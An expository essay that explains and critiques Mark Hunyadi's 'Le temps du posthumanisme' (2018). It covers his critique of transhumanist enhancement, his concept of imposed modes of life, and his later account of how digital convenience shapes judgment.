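# Mark Hunyadi's "Le temps du posthumanisme" (2018) as a diagnosis of the digital era

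## The book, its author and its terms

*Le temps du posthumanisme. Un diagnostic d'époque* ("The Time of Posthumanism: A Diagnosis of the Era") is a 2018 essay by the philosopher Mark Hunyadi, published by the French house Les Belles Lettres. It is about the idea that technology should remake human beings, from sharpening their minds and strengthening their bodies to making them immortal. Hunyadi rejects this idea and seeks to explain its popularity by the way people already live with machines.

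Later descriptions of the book tend to emphasise either its diagnosis of the digital era or its criticism of posthumanism. Martin (2021), introducing an interview with Hunyadi in the Belgian daily *Le Soir*, presents it as an analysis of the hold that new technologies have on today's world. *Déclaration universelle des droits de l’esprit humain*, Hunyadi's 2024 proposal for a declaration of the rights of the human mind, cites the 2018 book in a footnote to support his judgement that the posthumanist story is fanciful, confused and in many respects untrue. The two tasks are separate, since a critic can show that a forecast is nonsense without learning anything about the people who believe it, and can learn a good deal about them from a forecast even if it comes true.

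Hunyadi began the second task, the diagnosis, in an earlier essay for the journal *Études*, *Le défi politique du posthumanisme* ("The Political Challenge of Posthumanism") (Hunyadi, 2015). There he leaves the posthumanist project's assumptions about human nature to other philosophers and asks how the project came to sound plausible, even to its opponents. He concedes that this question deserves empirical work on who proposes the project, who pays for it and which media and universities pass it on, but says he will offer a philosophical reflection instead. The diagnosis therefore started as an interpretation, without a survey or case study behind it.

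### Hunyadi's path to the book

Hunyadi studied in Geneva, Paris and Frankfurt and worked for two years with Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of communication and democracy, before taking a doctorate in Geneva in 1995. These details come from *Mark Hunyadi*, a profile by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that follows emerging science. In 2004 he took a chair in moral and applied philosophy at Laval University in Quebec. In 2007 he moved to the Université catholique de Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium, where he teaches social, moral and political philosophy.

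Habermas belongs to critical theory, the Frankfurt tradition that studies society to find out what is wrong with it. In an article on that tradition, Hunyadi (2015) emphasizes that Habermas and his successor Axel Honneth start from what people experience when they communicate with one another or seek recognition, rather than from abstract principles that institutions then apply. Hunyadi's own work keeps the critical aim but turns to the habits and demands that a technical society imposes on people, which they seldom notice as a whole.

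His books approach this subject in stages. An early one, *Je est un clone* ("I Is a Clone", 2004), deals with technology's power over human nature and is listed in Université Grenoble Alpes' *Ce que le numérique fait à la vie de l'esprit*, a poster for one of his seminars. *L'Homme en contexte* (2012) and *La Tyrannie des modes de vie* (2015) lead more directly to the 2018 book. Lycée François Ier's *Le post-humanisme, miroir de nos modes de vie* (2019), an account of a public talk that Hunyadi gave at the business school INSEAD, presents his work on posthumanism as a continuation of the critical theory of society that he began in those two books.

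Hunyadi's *La Tyrannie des modes de vie* ("The Tyranny of Modes of Life") is subtitled "On the moral paradox of our time", and that paradox recurs in everything he later writes about machines. Modern societies protect individual rights more carefully than ever, a concern Hunyadi calls "petite éthique" (small ethics). He observes that the system meanwhile continues to impose ways of living over which individuals have no control. Ethics committees check that a new device respects privacy and does not injure its users, but nobody is responsible for asking whether a society full of such devices is one that its members would want.

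Hunyadi makes this complaint with fairly direct experience of the field. GESDA lists him as a member of the ethics committee of Orange, the French telecommunications company, and of a joint ethics committee serving four French research institutes. He also belongs to Louvain Bionics, a university centre that combines robotics and medicine, and was already a member at the time of the 2015 essay, according to its author note. Given his membership of the centre, he is unlikely to think that joining a device to a body is wrong in itself, and his definition of posthumanism does not require him to.

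### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanism is a movement to improve human capacities through technology. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957. According to a 2021 review in La Vie des idées of work by the philosopher Thierry Hoquet, Huxley had in mind an artificial evolution of humanity, through a eugenics that would create differences instead of eliminating people. Hunyadi's 2015 essay dates the movement's world association to 1998 and its manifesto, the Transhumanist Declaration, to 1999. The Declaration proclaims a moral right, for those who wish it, to use technology to extend their physical, mental or reproductive capacities and to have more control over their own lives.

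The means are nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, which Hunyadi and many others call the converging technologies because the four fields would work together on one object, the human being. A brain implant, for instance, needs materials engineered at a tiny scale, a surface that living tissue will tolerate, software to read the signals and a theory of what the signals mean. In his 2024 book Hunyadi connects the programme with a 2002 report known as NBIC, for the four fields. He describes the report as the work of a materials engineer and a psychologist of religion, meant to lend scientific backing to human enhancement.

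The usual reference for the project's most extreme form is Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and Google engineer, who forecasts a "singularity" for 2045. The Lycée François Ier account explains the singularity as the point at which intelligent machines definitively take power in society. Kurzweil himself is more optimistic and expects people to merge with their machines and share in the benefits. This merger matters for Hunyadi's vocabulary. In the INSEAD talk, posthumanism goes further than transhumanism, which aims only to improve people as far as available techniques allow. Posthumanism aims to leave humanity behind and create a "post-humanity" by hybridisation with machines.

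Hunyadi draws this distinction but then sets it aside. His reason appears in his reply to a common defence of transhumanism, that everyone is already a transhumanist because everyone uses tools, such as glasses, to do better than nature allows. Hunyadi answers that no technique is transhumanist by itself, since people have always needed tools to deal with nature, a point he takes from the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan. What makes something trans- or posthumanist is the project of organising a whole society around technology and then fitting people to what the technology permits. By that criterion, the two movements differ only in degree. The 2015 essay already treats them this way. It defines posthumanism as the school of thought that advocates improving humans through technology, which most writers would give as the definition of transhumanism, and uses the Transhumanist Declaration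 as an illustration. In 2024 Hunyadi writes of a single "trans- or posthumanist" narrative.

Other French-speaking philosophers distinguish transhumanism from posthumanism, with some justification. La Vie des idées reports that, for Hoquet, transhumans inherit and prolong biological evolution, while posthumans reject the biological material as obsolete. In the posthuman view, only the intelligence that evolution produced matters, and the body is just a support that mechanical and electronic parts could improve on. The two views disagree about what a person is, and someone who hopes for twenty more healthy years need not want to be software. Merging the terms helps Hunyadi see clearly what both programmes would do to a society, but it also obliges him to show that his objections apply to each, since an objection to dissolving people into machines may not apply to someone who wants only a better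 memory.

The usage of "posthumanism" has not settled, as André Comte-Sponville remarks in his foreword to a lecture by Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher whom Hunyadi quotes in 2015. Comte-Sponville takes posthumanism to be something like the final stage of transhumanism. Besnier (2023), in *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain*, also uses the word for a system of values to replace humanism. He met it in this sense in 1999, in a lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who held that humanism had depended on books and on letters between educated readers, and that a digital age would need values of its own. In Besnier's telling, Habermas, Hunyadi's former teacher, objected that this would allow beings such as clones, who could hardly acquire autonomy if someone else had programmed them.

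### The other posthumanism

Readers from literary or cultural theory may expect a different subject, because in much of the humanities "posthumanism" names a criticism of the belief that human beings stand at the centre of the world. Stefan Herbrechter, in *Posthumanisme Critique*, describes it as a continuing rereading of humanism that examines whom the idea of "humanity" has included and excluded, and that takes account of other species and the climate. Critical posthumanists do not propose to enhance human beings. Herbrechter counts transhumanism as one more humanism, an anticipated one, to which critical thought should seek alternatives. He also recognises a "popular" posthumanism of technological hopes and nightmares that mixes science with science fiction, which is much closer to Hunyadi's subject.

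Comparing the two uses of "posthumanism" with the work of the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard shows how far apart they are. Lyotard described the postmodern condition as one in which people no longer believe the grand stories of progress and liberation. Herbrechter models his posthumanism on Lyotard's work. In his account, the critical posthumanist wants to rewrite humanity as Lyotard wanted to rewrite modernity. Hunyadi, in a footnote to the 2015 essay, says that posthumanism differs from Lyotard's postmodernism because it is a grand story, about liberating human beings from the limits of their natural condition. Both men can be right, since they are describing different things. Hunyadi's criticisms of posthumanism therefore do not apply to Herbrechter, and evidence about the academic movement cannot count for or against Hunyadi's diagnosis.

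### Mode of life, and a likely misreading

The diagnosis depends on the term "mode de vie", or mode of life. Hunyadi (2017), in *Democracy beyond liberalism*, explains it in English as the durable expectations that the system imposes on people. Hunyadi (2019), in *Du sujet de droit au sujet libidinal* ("From the Subject of Rights to the Libidinal Subject"), an article on digital tools in the journal *Esprit*, adds that nobody wanted these expectations and that they leave the individual no real choice.

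The English word "lifestyle" is therefore a bad translation. People choose a lifestyle, and can drop vegetarianism or take up cycling, but they do not choose whether their bank, employer and tax office expect them to have a working internet connection. Hunyadi also distinguishes modes of life from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's habitus, the lasting dispositions a person acquires through upbringing. Sociologists use habitus to explain how people come to act as they do, whereas a mode of life consists of demands made on people from outside. The examples in the 2015 essay are deliberately small: the recorded telephone voice whose instructions the caller follows, the beep that prompts a driver to fasten the seat belt, and the touch screen of the cash machine.

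For Hunyadi, posthumanism remains a project, although the title "The time of posthumanism" sounds like the announcement that a posthuman age has begun. In the INSEAD talk he says that the posthumanist world does not exist yet. La Vie des idées, on Hoquet, comes closer to announcing such an age when it remarks that the replacement of the body has in a sense started with the mobile phone. Herbrechter (2025) also denies that posthumanism is a new epoch, but for a different reason, which is that humanism keeps reappearing inside every attempt to overcome it. Hunyadi argues that the mode of life already exists, and the 2015 essay says that the posthumanist project grafts itself onto it with ease. The customer at the cash machine is not a cyborg and has not signed up to any programme, but she is used to doing what a screen tells her, so a proposal to let machines improve her as well may seem to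 her like the next step.

Hunyadi never predicted that the laboratories working on immortality would succeed, so his diagnosis would hold even if they all closed tomorrow. It would be weakened if people turned out to have far more say over their technical surroundings than he believes, or if the appeal of posthumanist ideas had no connection with living among obedient and demanding machines. His 2024 book does tie the posthumanist project more closely to the present. In it he writes that the posthumanist story has already "contaminated" people's minds, and that technology companies are working to make it come true by spreading devices that tie people to the network. But he also says he wrote the book to help keep the prophecy from fulfilling itself, so he doesn't seem to think it has already done so.

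### The texts behind the argument

The evidence here for Hunyadi's argument comes from texts written before and after 2018, not from the chapters of the book. *Le défi politique du posthumanisme* is the most solid source for the diagnosis because it gives a complete argument in his own words, though it is three years older than the book and he may have changed his mind about details in between. The *Esprit* article appeared in March 2019, soon after the book, but its subject is the convenience of digital tools, and it refers back to *La Tyrannie des modes de vie* for the theory of modes of life. It shows how Hunyadi was thinking about digital life at the time, but not what he wrote about Kurzweil. The *Déclaration universelle* gives a retrospective view, written after the release of ChatGPT.

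The INSEAD talk of 10 January 2019 is the nearest to the book in theme and date. The fullest account of it is the Lycée François Ier text, which a secondary-school student wrote ten days later. It is careful, and it is the only one of these texts that sets out at any length Hunyadi's case against the posthumanists' claims about improvement and freedom. The student closes with a quotation that matches the final page of the 2015 essay almost word for word, which suggests that Hunyadi's position had held steady over the four years. But where the essay calls for an institution "du commun", meaning what people hold and decide in common, the student has "du bien commun", of the common good. A political philosopher would not treat these similar phrases as interchangeable, so the account is good evidence for Hunyadi's reasoning but weaker evidence for his exact terms.

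## Hunyadi's arguments against the project of improving humans

### The case for enhancement

Transhumanists start from the claim that improving people makes their lives better. Gilbert Hottois's *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013) surveys the philosophers who defend this claim. Hottois, a Belgian philosopher of technology, sympathised with the movement, and his approach to it is the reverse of Hunyadi's. In *Humain, transhumain*, a 2018 review of a later book by Hottois, Stanislas Deprez cites the preface's remark that Hottois studies transhumanism for itself and not as a symptom of something else.

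John Harris, one of the boldest philosophers in the survey, holds that a stronger body, a better memory or a longer life is good in itself, whatever its effect on society. He describes human history as a long series of enhancements, from cut stone and language to printing and the internet, each of which somebody could have opposed as unnatural or elitist. He argues that the state bears the burden of proof and needs very serious reasons to forbid people from improving themselves.

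The argument extends to parents, who already try to improve their children. In *Can Genetic Enhancement Be Obligatory?*, Mark Neunder (2005) asks why, if it is good to give children education, culture and sport, we should not also make them bigger, faster or smarter. Hunyadi reports that posthumanists call this "reproductive freedom", which would include altering a child's genome to produce an athlete or a scientist. Allen Buchanan and three co-authors, whom Hottois also discusses, appeal to justice instead. Societies compensate people for bad luck at birth with money, free care and special schooling. If genetic engineering could correct the bad luck itself, they argue, a society that believes in equal opportunity would be hypocritical to refuse it.

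Harris also treats the choice to enhance oneself as a freedom like any other, and transhumanists often cite glasses as an enhancement that nobody minds.

### Schooling and genetic design

Hunyadi accepts that school improves children's abilities and how they get on with others, but he denies that genetic alteration is the same kind of thing. According to the Lycée François Ier account of his INSEAD talk, he said that schooling relies on a perfectibility that all children have, whereas technology acts on the child directly. Parents may seek the child's well-being either way, but through schooling they treat the child as an autonomous being whom they can help to improve itself, and through technology as a heap of cells. He concludes that wanting the best for one's children is different from wanting to improve them. He had drawn a similar contrast in 2015, writing that posthumanists had replaced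 perfectibility with "constructivism", the wish to manufacture human performance at will by means external to people's natural dispositions.

One sentence in the student's account attributes to Hunyadi the view that genetic manipulation can reach the same goal as a long and patient education, only more surely, faster and more cheaply. He was almost certainly stating his opponents' reasoning. The sentence comes in the middle of the student's explanation of the school analogy, just after "reproductive freedom" and just before the posthumanists' equation of educating with improving, and Hunyadi's rebuttal follows a few lines later.

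The contrast between helping a child and acting on it is less sharp than Hunyadi makes it. Parents who have their babies vaccinated intervene directly on the child's body, yet nobody accuses them of seeing the child as a heap of cells. Harris compares a gene for disease resistance to a vaccine, and Hunyadi's distinction gives no obvious reason to reject the comparison. A better memory is a similar case, since the child would still have to learn things and the teacher would still depend on the child's effort. In his 2003 paper *Human Genetic Enhancements*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours changes that open more possibilities than they close, and he gives better memory as an example. Hunyadi's argument is stronger against parents who set out to produce an athlete or a scientist, because they are trying to settle in advance something the child should work out for itself.

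Hunyadi's phrase "heap of cells" is close to Habermas's complaint that genetic selection treats children as objects, which Habermas raised in addition to his worry about autonomy. In *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship* (2010), Terrance McConnell argues that Habermas's objections fail and tries to explain why so many people find them convincing. Hunyadi would therefore need an answer to McConnell.

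Hottois makes a more fundamental objection to the preference for schooling. He complains that traditional humanists can imagine improving people only by improving their surroundings or by "symbolic" means such as education and fairer institutions. He thinks this view depends on a partly obsolete image of human beings, which takes account of history but hardly of evolution. According to Deprez, Hottois counts language as one technique among others in the later book. If he is right, a lesson and a gene therapy are both ways of altering an organism. But even a thorough materialist can see that they work differently. A lesson changes a child only if the child follows it, and the child can argue with it or ignore it, whereas gene therapy works without the child's cooperation. Hunyadi's distinction therefore holds, but it doesn't apply to adults who decide to alter themselves, so he needs another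 argument for them.

### The freedom to enhance oneself

Hunyadi argues that people can exercise freedom of conscience, expression or movement in all sorts of circumstances, but can exercise the freedom to enhance themselves only in a technical setting designed for it. To guarantee that freedom, someone must first build a posthumanist world. He therefore calls the freedom to enhance oneself an ideological lure that hides a plan to bring technology into every part of human beings and their society. In that world, he argues, dissenters would be free only to live on the margins, and only if nobody had already configured them genetically.

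As it stands, this argument would also count against the freedom to drive, which needs a built world of roads, fuel, licences and insurers, yet few people would call that freedom a sham. The transhumanist demand can also be quite modest. Hottois reports that Bostrom asks at least for a negative right to cognitive enhancement, meaning that the state must not forbid it, and leaves public funding for each society to decide. A legal memory pill would need a pharmacy to sell it, which is far less than a posthumanist world.

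Cars do, however, illustrate the worry, because planners rebuilt many towns around driving, and people without a car now have trouble getting to work or buying food there. In his 2024 book, Hunyadi mentions the car, along with the washing machine and the mobile phone, as an invention with lasting and irreversible effects on the whole of society. His argument would be better if he dropped the claim that enhancement is unlike every other freedom and argued instead that some freedoms, once enough people use them, make it hard for everyone else to abstain.

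Deprez makes almost the same point against Hottois. Transhumanists grant everyone the right to refuse enhancement, but he writes that where people compete for jobs, this right may be purely formal and mask an obligation to keep enhancing oneself or lose one's place. He adds that transhumanists see the danger of a two-tier society, but that their only remedy is enhancement for all, which would hardly relieve the pressure. His objection applies wherever a profession is competitive and a drug works, so it covers modest transhumanist proposals as well as extreme ones such as merging with machines.

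Some defenders of enhancement also undermine the freedom argument. Harris calls enhancement a moral duty that the state should encourage but not impose. Hottois, in Deprez's summary, regards it as both an individual right and a collective duty. Nobody has a duty to exercise a freedom such as freedom of movement, so philosophers who call enhancement a duty no longer treat it as just another freedom.

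### Glasses

Hunyadi objects to organising society around technology, not to the use of tools. He agrees with Hottois that human beings are technical by nature, or, as Hottois puts it, natural cyborgs. Hottois concludes from this that the line between repair and enhancement is blurred, and the examples he reports from Harris make this plausible. A drug for an ageing memory or a gene that protects a healthy person from disease could count as either.

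In a 2009 report on enhancement for the European Parliament, German and Dutch researchers exclude glasses by definition. Hottois explains that they count only interventions in the body, which leaves out ordinary external devices, education and exercise. They also note that even when therapy and enhancement overlap, a successful therapy ends with a cure, while enhancement follows desire and need never end.

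The blurred line between therapy and enhancement is a good reply to critics who would allow medicine and forbid everything else, but it has little force against Hunyadi, who doesn't rely on that line. He would object to a society organised around technology even if it used only therapies. But his criterion doesn't settle whether any particular drug or implant is acceptable. It also requires somebody to have the project of reorganising society, and in 2015 he wrote that nobody had ever explicitly intended to make a technological society, which grew out of many separate inventions. If so, the posthumanists are a small group with a plan in a society that developed without one. He has to explain what connects them to everyone else, and part of his explanation is the market.

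### A market utopia

In the INSEAD talk, Hunyadi called posthumanism a market utopia. In his view, all the speculation about progress is a pretext for advanced capitalism to acquire the one thing it never could, the human being. Computing, he says, has turned all information into data that companies can sell. Biotechnologists, as he had noted in 2015, break living things down into elementary parts, which companies can patent. Posthumanists describe body and mind as systematically deficient, so there is always a remedy to sell. His examples include a boy's attention deficit, ageing, social justice and climate change, all of which become engineering problems.

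Hunyadi also objects that posthumanists want to improve human nature instead of everyone's living conditions, and so they look at people's biology and ignore the world around them. He calls this a project of depoliticisation. His example of the inattentive boy illustrates the problem. A drug may well help the boy, but once the adults around him have decided that the trouble is in his brain, they have less reason to ask about the size of his class or what his school demands of him. According to Hottois's summary, the 2009 European report contains a similar warning against treating only the individual when society is also at fault.

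Guillaume Fauvel (2024), in *Le transhumanisme au service de l'idéologie du travail*, reaches much the same conclusion by analysing work. He argues that employers today want people who constantly learn and adapt, and that transhumanism encourages workers to see their entire humanity as capital to invest in. He takes the "ideology of work" from Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, and his account of exploitation from Marx. He borrows the *animal laborans*, a being that labours only to keep itself alive, from Hannah Arendt. People then hope to transform themselves through technology instead of transforming the world through politics. Fauvel also remarks that life expectancy and alienation can increase together, which Hunyadi could use against the claim that improvement always raises well-being.

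Fauvel does not cite Hunyadi, and his bibliography lists neither the 2015 essay nor the 2018 book. Still, their agreement is probably not fully independent, because Hunyadi's 2015 essay draws on Ellul and Arendt, whom Fauvel also uses. Their charge would be stronger with evidence that people who believe in enhancement care less about changing society. Fauvel ends more hopefully, pointing to social movements as proof that people have not given up on politics.

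Marc Roux, president of the French transhumanist association, had already answered criticism of this kind in *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre* (2017), the year before Hunyadi's book came out. He says French critics describe the libertarian movement that began in California and have missed how it changed. He cites internal surveys of an international association with about 2,000 members, in which more than 40% identified with "technoprogressivism", roughly a left-wing transhumanism, and around 20% were libertarians. He insists that the new techniques in no way exclude education, law or political action. He also points out that physical and cognitive inequalities at birth are an important source of social inequality, so anyone who cares about living conditions has a reason to care about biology.

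Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* likewise counts economic, social and institutional design among the movement's concerns. Hunyadi finds it strange that people who claim to serve humanity want to dissolve it into machines. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil but not of Roux, whose association is sceptical about uploading minds, freezing the dead and the singularity.

So Hunyadi's "instead of" misdescribes what these transhumanists say they want. Yet two passages in Roux's talk support him. Roux admits that it is mostly the big technology companies that make the transhumanism that actually exists, which is close to Hunyadi's charge about the market. He also reports that many transhumanists have as one of their greatest hopes, perhaps the greatest, improving human behaviour by acting on the brain. Without this, he says, nothing fundamental may ever change, and revolutions may keep repeating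 themselves. Anyone who believes that has a good reason to put biology before politics. The charge of depoliticisation is therefore fair against one strand of transhumanist thought, but exaggerated when applied to the whole movement.

### Who speaks for humanity

Hunyadi also questions the competence of the project's leaders. He said at INSEAD that they are industrialists, engineers and computer scientists, with no biologists, doctors or physiologists among them. In his view, they do not understand life and have no legitimate claim to speak about it.

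Hunyadi's argument about credentials is his weakest. Whether Kurzweil's forecast is true doesn't depend on what he studied. The movement also has biologists among its forerunners, including Huxley and the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, whom Hottois lists among its early figures. Hunyadi describes the NBIC report's two authors dismissively and doesn't mention, as Hottois does, that they edited a thick collection of papers by researchers from universities, industry and federal agencies. A strict rule about credentials would also count against Hunyadi himself, a philosopher who writes about genetic engineering.

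Someone's lack of training is a reason not to take their word for a claim, but the claim still needs examining. *Transhumanisme*, in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, contains a better objection to mind uploading. To copy a mind, engineers would have to know how the brain works and how one brain differs from another, and biologists currently have no explanation of how a brain becomes the brain of a particular person. A physiologist who believed in uploading would face the same difficulty as a software engineer.

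In his 2024 book Hunyadi asks the more interesting question of why people listen to these entrepreneurs at all. He quotes Elon Musk on humanity's choice between spreading to other planets and dying out, and Mark Zuckerberg on the need for a global community. He grants them their success in business and can find no rational ground for treating them as prophets. His explanation is a piece of reasoning that he calls the "syllogism of Silicon", which goes as follows:

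1. Technology has more hold over social and individual life than ever before. It used to assist human beings, and has now become the condition in which they live.
2. This hold has grown in parallel with capitalism, which has recently turned into digital capitalism. The market therefore guides innovation now, and the natural process of adaptation no longer does.
3. Private technology giants therefore set the agenda for the human condition and hold the keys to its future.

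Hunyadi says that the syllogism is illegitimate by the standards of reason but valid for the world as it is. One logical gap is that the first two steps would also be true of a market of thousands of small firms, so the conclusion needs another premise, that a few companies dominate. Another is that even if a handful of companies do steer the future, it doesn't follow that their owners know what would be good for people. Neither gap matters much to Hunyadi, because he is explaining why people defer to the entrepreneurs and does not think they should. A simpler explanation, which he does not rule out, would be that people listen to the rich and successful on almost any subject.

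Belief in the syllogism could also make the posthumanist prophecy self-fulfilling. Refuting Kurzweil's claims about biology would do little to prevent this, since people never deferred to the entrepreneurs because of such claims.

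## Posthumanism as a symptom of digital life

In 2015 Hunyadi called posthumanism a "chemically pure" symptom of the values behind contemporary modes of life. He therefore looks for what in ordinary life makes Kurzweil's promises sound reasonable. The student who reported on the INSEAD talk for the Lycée François Ier refers readers to the 2018 book for this view of posthumanism, so the general idea does belong to the book, but the detailed steps of the argument come from the 2015 essay.

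### From the seat-belt beep to the cyborg

Hunyadi's argument begins with how recorded telephone voices and seat-belt beeps get people used to following instructions from machines. Household robots go a step further, and he lists the androids that forecasters promise next, which would keep old people company, mind children, guard prisons and monitor their owners' diet and mood. He says in a footnote that he invented none of his examples. He quotes a May 2014 report in *Le Figaro* about a Hong Kong investment firm that gave a program called Vital a vote on its board of directors.

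Hunyadi attributes this kind of society to what he calls emergence, rather than to a plan or to chance. Many separate actions, each of them deliberate, add up to a general result that nobody wanted as such. Traffic jams form this way, since every driver means to drive and none means to cause a jam. Drivers can see the jam they are in, but a mode of life mostly escapes notice, Hunyadi thinks, because separate groups of experts look at progress in medicine, computing and telecommunications. Engineers who have spent their careers building robots can presumably accept a society full of them, but nobody has asked the people who will live in it. Hunyadi treats each purchase as tacit consent to that society.

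Posthumanism then looks like the next step. Hunyadi thinks its supporters express the values of this way of life with spectacular naivety, because they want improvement and immortality for their own sake, without asking about meaning or justice. They also benefit from everyone else's habits, since people who have accepted one device after another easily come to see a merger with machines as inevitable. Hunyadi concludes that the real enemy is the thoughtlessness with which modes of life develop. If he is right, refuting the posthumanists' arguments, as he also tries to do, does not address the main problem.

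The step from habit to posthumanism is the hardest part of Hunyadi's argument to accept, because it connects the docility of obeying a cash machine with the great ambition of wanting to live for ever. If the first attitude prepares people for the second, the two must have something in common besides machines. Hunyadi's best suggestion about what they share comes from housework.

### The robot vacuum cleaner

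A robot vacuum cleaner saves its owner a repetitive chore, and Hunyadi grants that this is good from a utilitarian standpoint. But he thinks chores are also part of how people relate to their immediate surroundings. If robots did all the housework, he argues, people would no longer need to struggle against dirt, wear and decay, and would be cut off from a world they no longer inhabited. Arendt called this struggle with the cycles of nature "labour". Hunyadi writes that people freed from all of it would float comfortably above an insipid world. Posthumanists want the same release on a larger scale, from the body, which also wears out.

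Hunyadi says that he is not praising drudgery, and that people have always found someone more dependent than themselves to do it. But this second point weakens his example. Aristocrats with servants never swept a floor, so if sweeping keeps people in touch with the world, the rich lost touch with it long before there were robots. His later articles raise two more difficulties. In *Condition de l'homme numérique* ("The Condition of Digital Man"), Hunyadi (2018) notes that maintaining the robots is a new form of labour. Hunyadi (2019) recalls that when people no longer had to fetch water from the village well, they lost some company but gained time for other experiences. Similarly, the owner of the vacuum cleaner may spend her free half-hour weeding the garden.

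Hunyadi uses the example against the neutrality thesis, the view that tools are morally indifferent and only their uses are good or bad. He says he knows of no thesis more false or more harmful. Following Ellul, he argues that tools belong to a system that shapes the people in it until they share its norms. In 2018 he added that even a simple tool changes how its user sees herself, since a person who drives in a nail with a hammer discovers that she can do so. He used the hammer again in 2024 to argue that no technique is neutral, because each one rearranges how people live.

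A defender of the neutrality thesis could accept all this and reply that the rearrangement may be good or bad. Hunyadi has shown that people who judge a tool one use at a time will miss some of its effects, but not that those effects are harmful. Judging that would require looking at the rearrangement as a whole.

### The ethical paradox

Committees approve robots one at a time, but nobody is responsible for judging the way of life that results. Hunyadi calls this the ethical paradox, in which societies scrupulously respect individual rights while preparing a world that is "perhaps ethically detestable".

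Suppose a care home buys a companion robot that is safe, keeps its data private and talks only to residents who have agreed to it. The home has acted reasonably. If most homes do the same and then hire fewer staff, later residents will agree to the robot because there is hardly anyone else to talk to. Nobody has violated their rights, and no committee has considered whether old age should be like this. The paradox would remain even if most residents enjoyed the robots, since Hunyadi's complaint is also about who decides.

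In *Comment le libéralisme produit le paternalisme* ("How Liberalism Produces Paternalism", May 2019), Hunyadi went further and blamed liberalism itself. By putting individual rights first, he argues, liberal societies end up imposing ways of life that individuals cannot escape, and their minimal ethics gives them no means of judging the result. He makes the same causal claim in another text, saying that the primacy of "petite éthique" starts the mechanism. The *Esprit* article of March 2019 explains the link by arguing that rights encouraged the growth of markets and innovation, which together produced the new expectations. But China, with much weaker protection of individual rights, has digitised daily life at least as thoroughly, so liberal rights can't be a necessary part of the explanation.

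### How the diagnosis became digital

The vacuum cleaner example does not depend on data or networks. Hunyadi developed the digital part of his diagnosis in articles from 2018 onwards, and it would be a mistake to read all of it back into the book. *Condition de l'homme numérique* cites the book, and a footnote refers to the book's second chapter for a discussion of Hottois. But Hunyadi says in the article that he is concerned more with an industry that competes for people's attention and desire than with the changes to the body that posthumanists plan.

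Hunyadi argues that older machines changed people by changing their surroundings, whereas digital devices act directly on the mind by bypassing deliberation and appealing to desire. Arendt had divided human activity into labour, political action and the making of durable things. Sending a greeting just to show that one is online fits none of these categories, so Hunyadi adds "occupation", which fills the mind as an army occupies foreign territory. He attributes it to the "principle of convenience", people's tendency to choose whatever takes the least effort. Companies exploit this tendency by prompting users to click reflexively on suggestions based on their own past behaviour, and by steering them towards things that have already caught other people's attention. People then behave more and more alike while believing that they are following their own preferences.

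In the *Esprit* article Hunyadi adds that digital tools have a double purpose. A thermometer serves only the person who reads it, while a weather app also serves a system that collects data about its users. He claims that people had never before used tools that were not made for the use they make of them. This is an overstatement, since commercial television has long entertained viewers in order to sell their attention to advertisers. But a television still works if nobody measures the audience, while recommendation sites and social networks could not function without their users' data.

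The title of Hunyadi's *Esprit* article refers to a passage from the legal subject to the "libidinal" subject. The legal subject is a person whose autonomy and private life the law protects. The libidinal subject is guided by convenience more than by liberty, equality or solidarity. Hunyadi uses "libidinal" in Augustine's broad sense of desire, without Freud's emphasis on sex. As evidence, he points out that people kept using Facebook because it is so practical, even after they heard that Cambridge Analytica had taken users' data to profile American voters. He thinks the law is changing too, through "nudging", which he describes as steering people with taxes, bonuses and other rewards. This misdescribes the idea, because Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book he cites, defined a nudge as something that leaves economic incentives largely alone.

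Hunyadi (2020) makes the clearest connection between digital life and posthumanism in *L'idée d'un droit à un avenir ouvert* ("The Idea of a Right to an Open Future"), where he compares a traveller who explores with a map to a driver who follows a GPS and so lives out a forecast. He considers GPS a brilliant invention and would have only praise for it if its influence stopped at transport, but he worries that a predicted future is becoming the norm for every kind of action. On the scale of society he calls this "futurism", a term he credits to the 2018 book. It means talking about the future in the future tense, as in "in five years we will all do this", when nobody knows enough to say more than "might". He argues that transhumanists only exaggerate what companies and public administrations already do when they base their direction on predictable indicators.

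Futurism links posthumanism to digital life better than housework does, because posthumanists and ordinary planners demonstrably share this habit of speech. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a clear example. In the 2021 interview with Martin, Hunyadi added a motive besides convenience, saying that people give themselves up to the machine in exchange for the security it is supposed to offer.

By 2024 Hunyadi was calling digital technology a "technology of the mind", by which he means a technology of people's relation to the world. They find their way by GPS, pay through online banking and deal with the tax office through a website. Each time they must first do what the system requires, such as opening an account, choosing a password and filling in set boxes. He imagines a customer who smiles at a cash machine in the hope that it will pay out. She has misunderstood how the system works and will get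 no money. A bank clerk would not pay out for a smile either, but he could help a customer who had forgotten her code.

Hunyadi distinguishes this intrusion from a breach of privacy. Once everyone expects an immediate reply to a message, people experience time differently, even if no company looks at their data. Data protection law was not designed to address such a change.

### Mediation, delegation and loss of skill

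Hunyadi moves freely between three claims: that machines mediate what people do, that people hand their judgments over to machines, and that people are losing the ability to judge. Each needs different evidence. Anyone who has tried to deal with a bank without the internet can confirm that machines mediate much of what people do. But this doesn't establish the other two claims, since a novelist who writes on a computer still judges every sentence, and a customer who banks online still decides whom to pay.

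Hunyadi's main example of delegated judgment is the recommendation site. In 2019 he argued that people who choose a restaurant by its ratings are calculating their likely pleasure and insuring themselves against disappointment, which spares them the effort of forming their own opinion. He concedes that the part left to judgment is "not nil", since users still have to choose between sites and decide which comments to believe. He might also have mentioned that diners relied on guidebooks and friends long before algorithms.

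Hunyadi is more moderate about the loss of ability than some of his phrases suggest. In 2018 he wrote of a "tendential fall in the rate of rationality", but in 2024 he said that the mind keeps its chief faculty, the ability to be guided by what doesn't yet exist, whether an omelette or the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. In his view, digital ease only numbs this faculty, like a muscle that has rested too long. He cites a French survey of 21,000 people, which the Observatoire santé PRO BTP published in January 2024, on habits such as taking a smartphone to the table, to bed and to the toilet. The survey is good evidence that people find it hard to put their phones down, but it did not measure their judgment.

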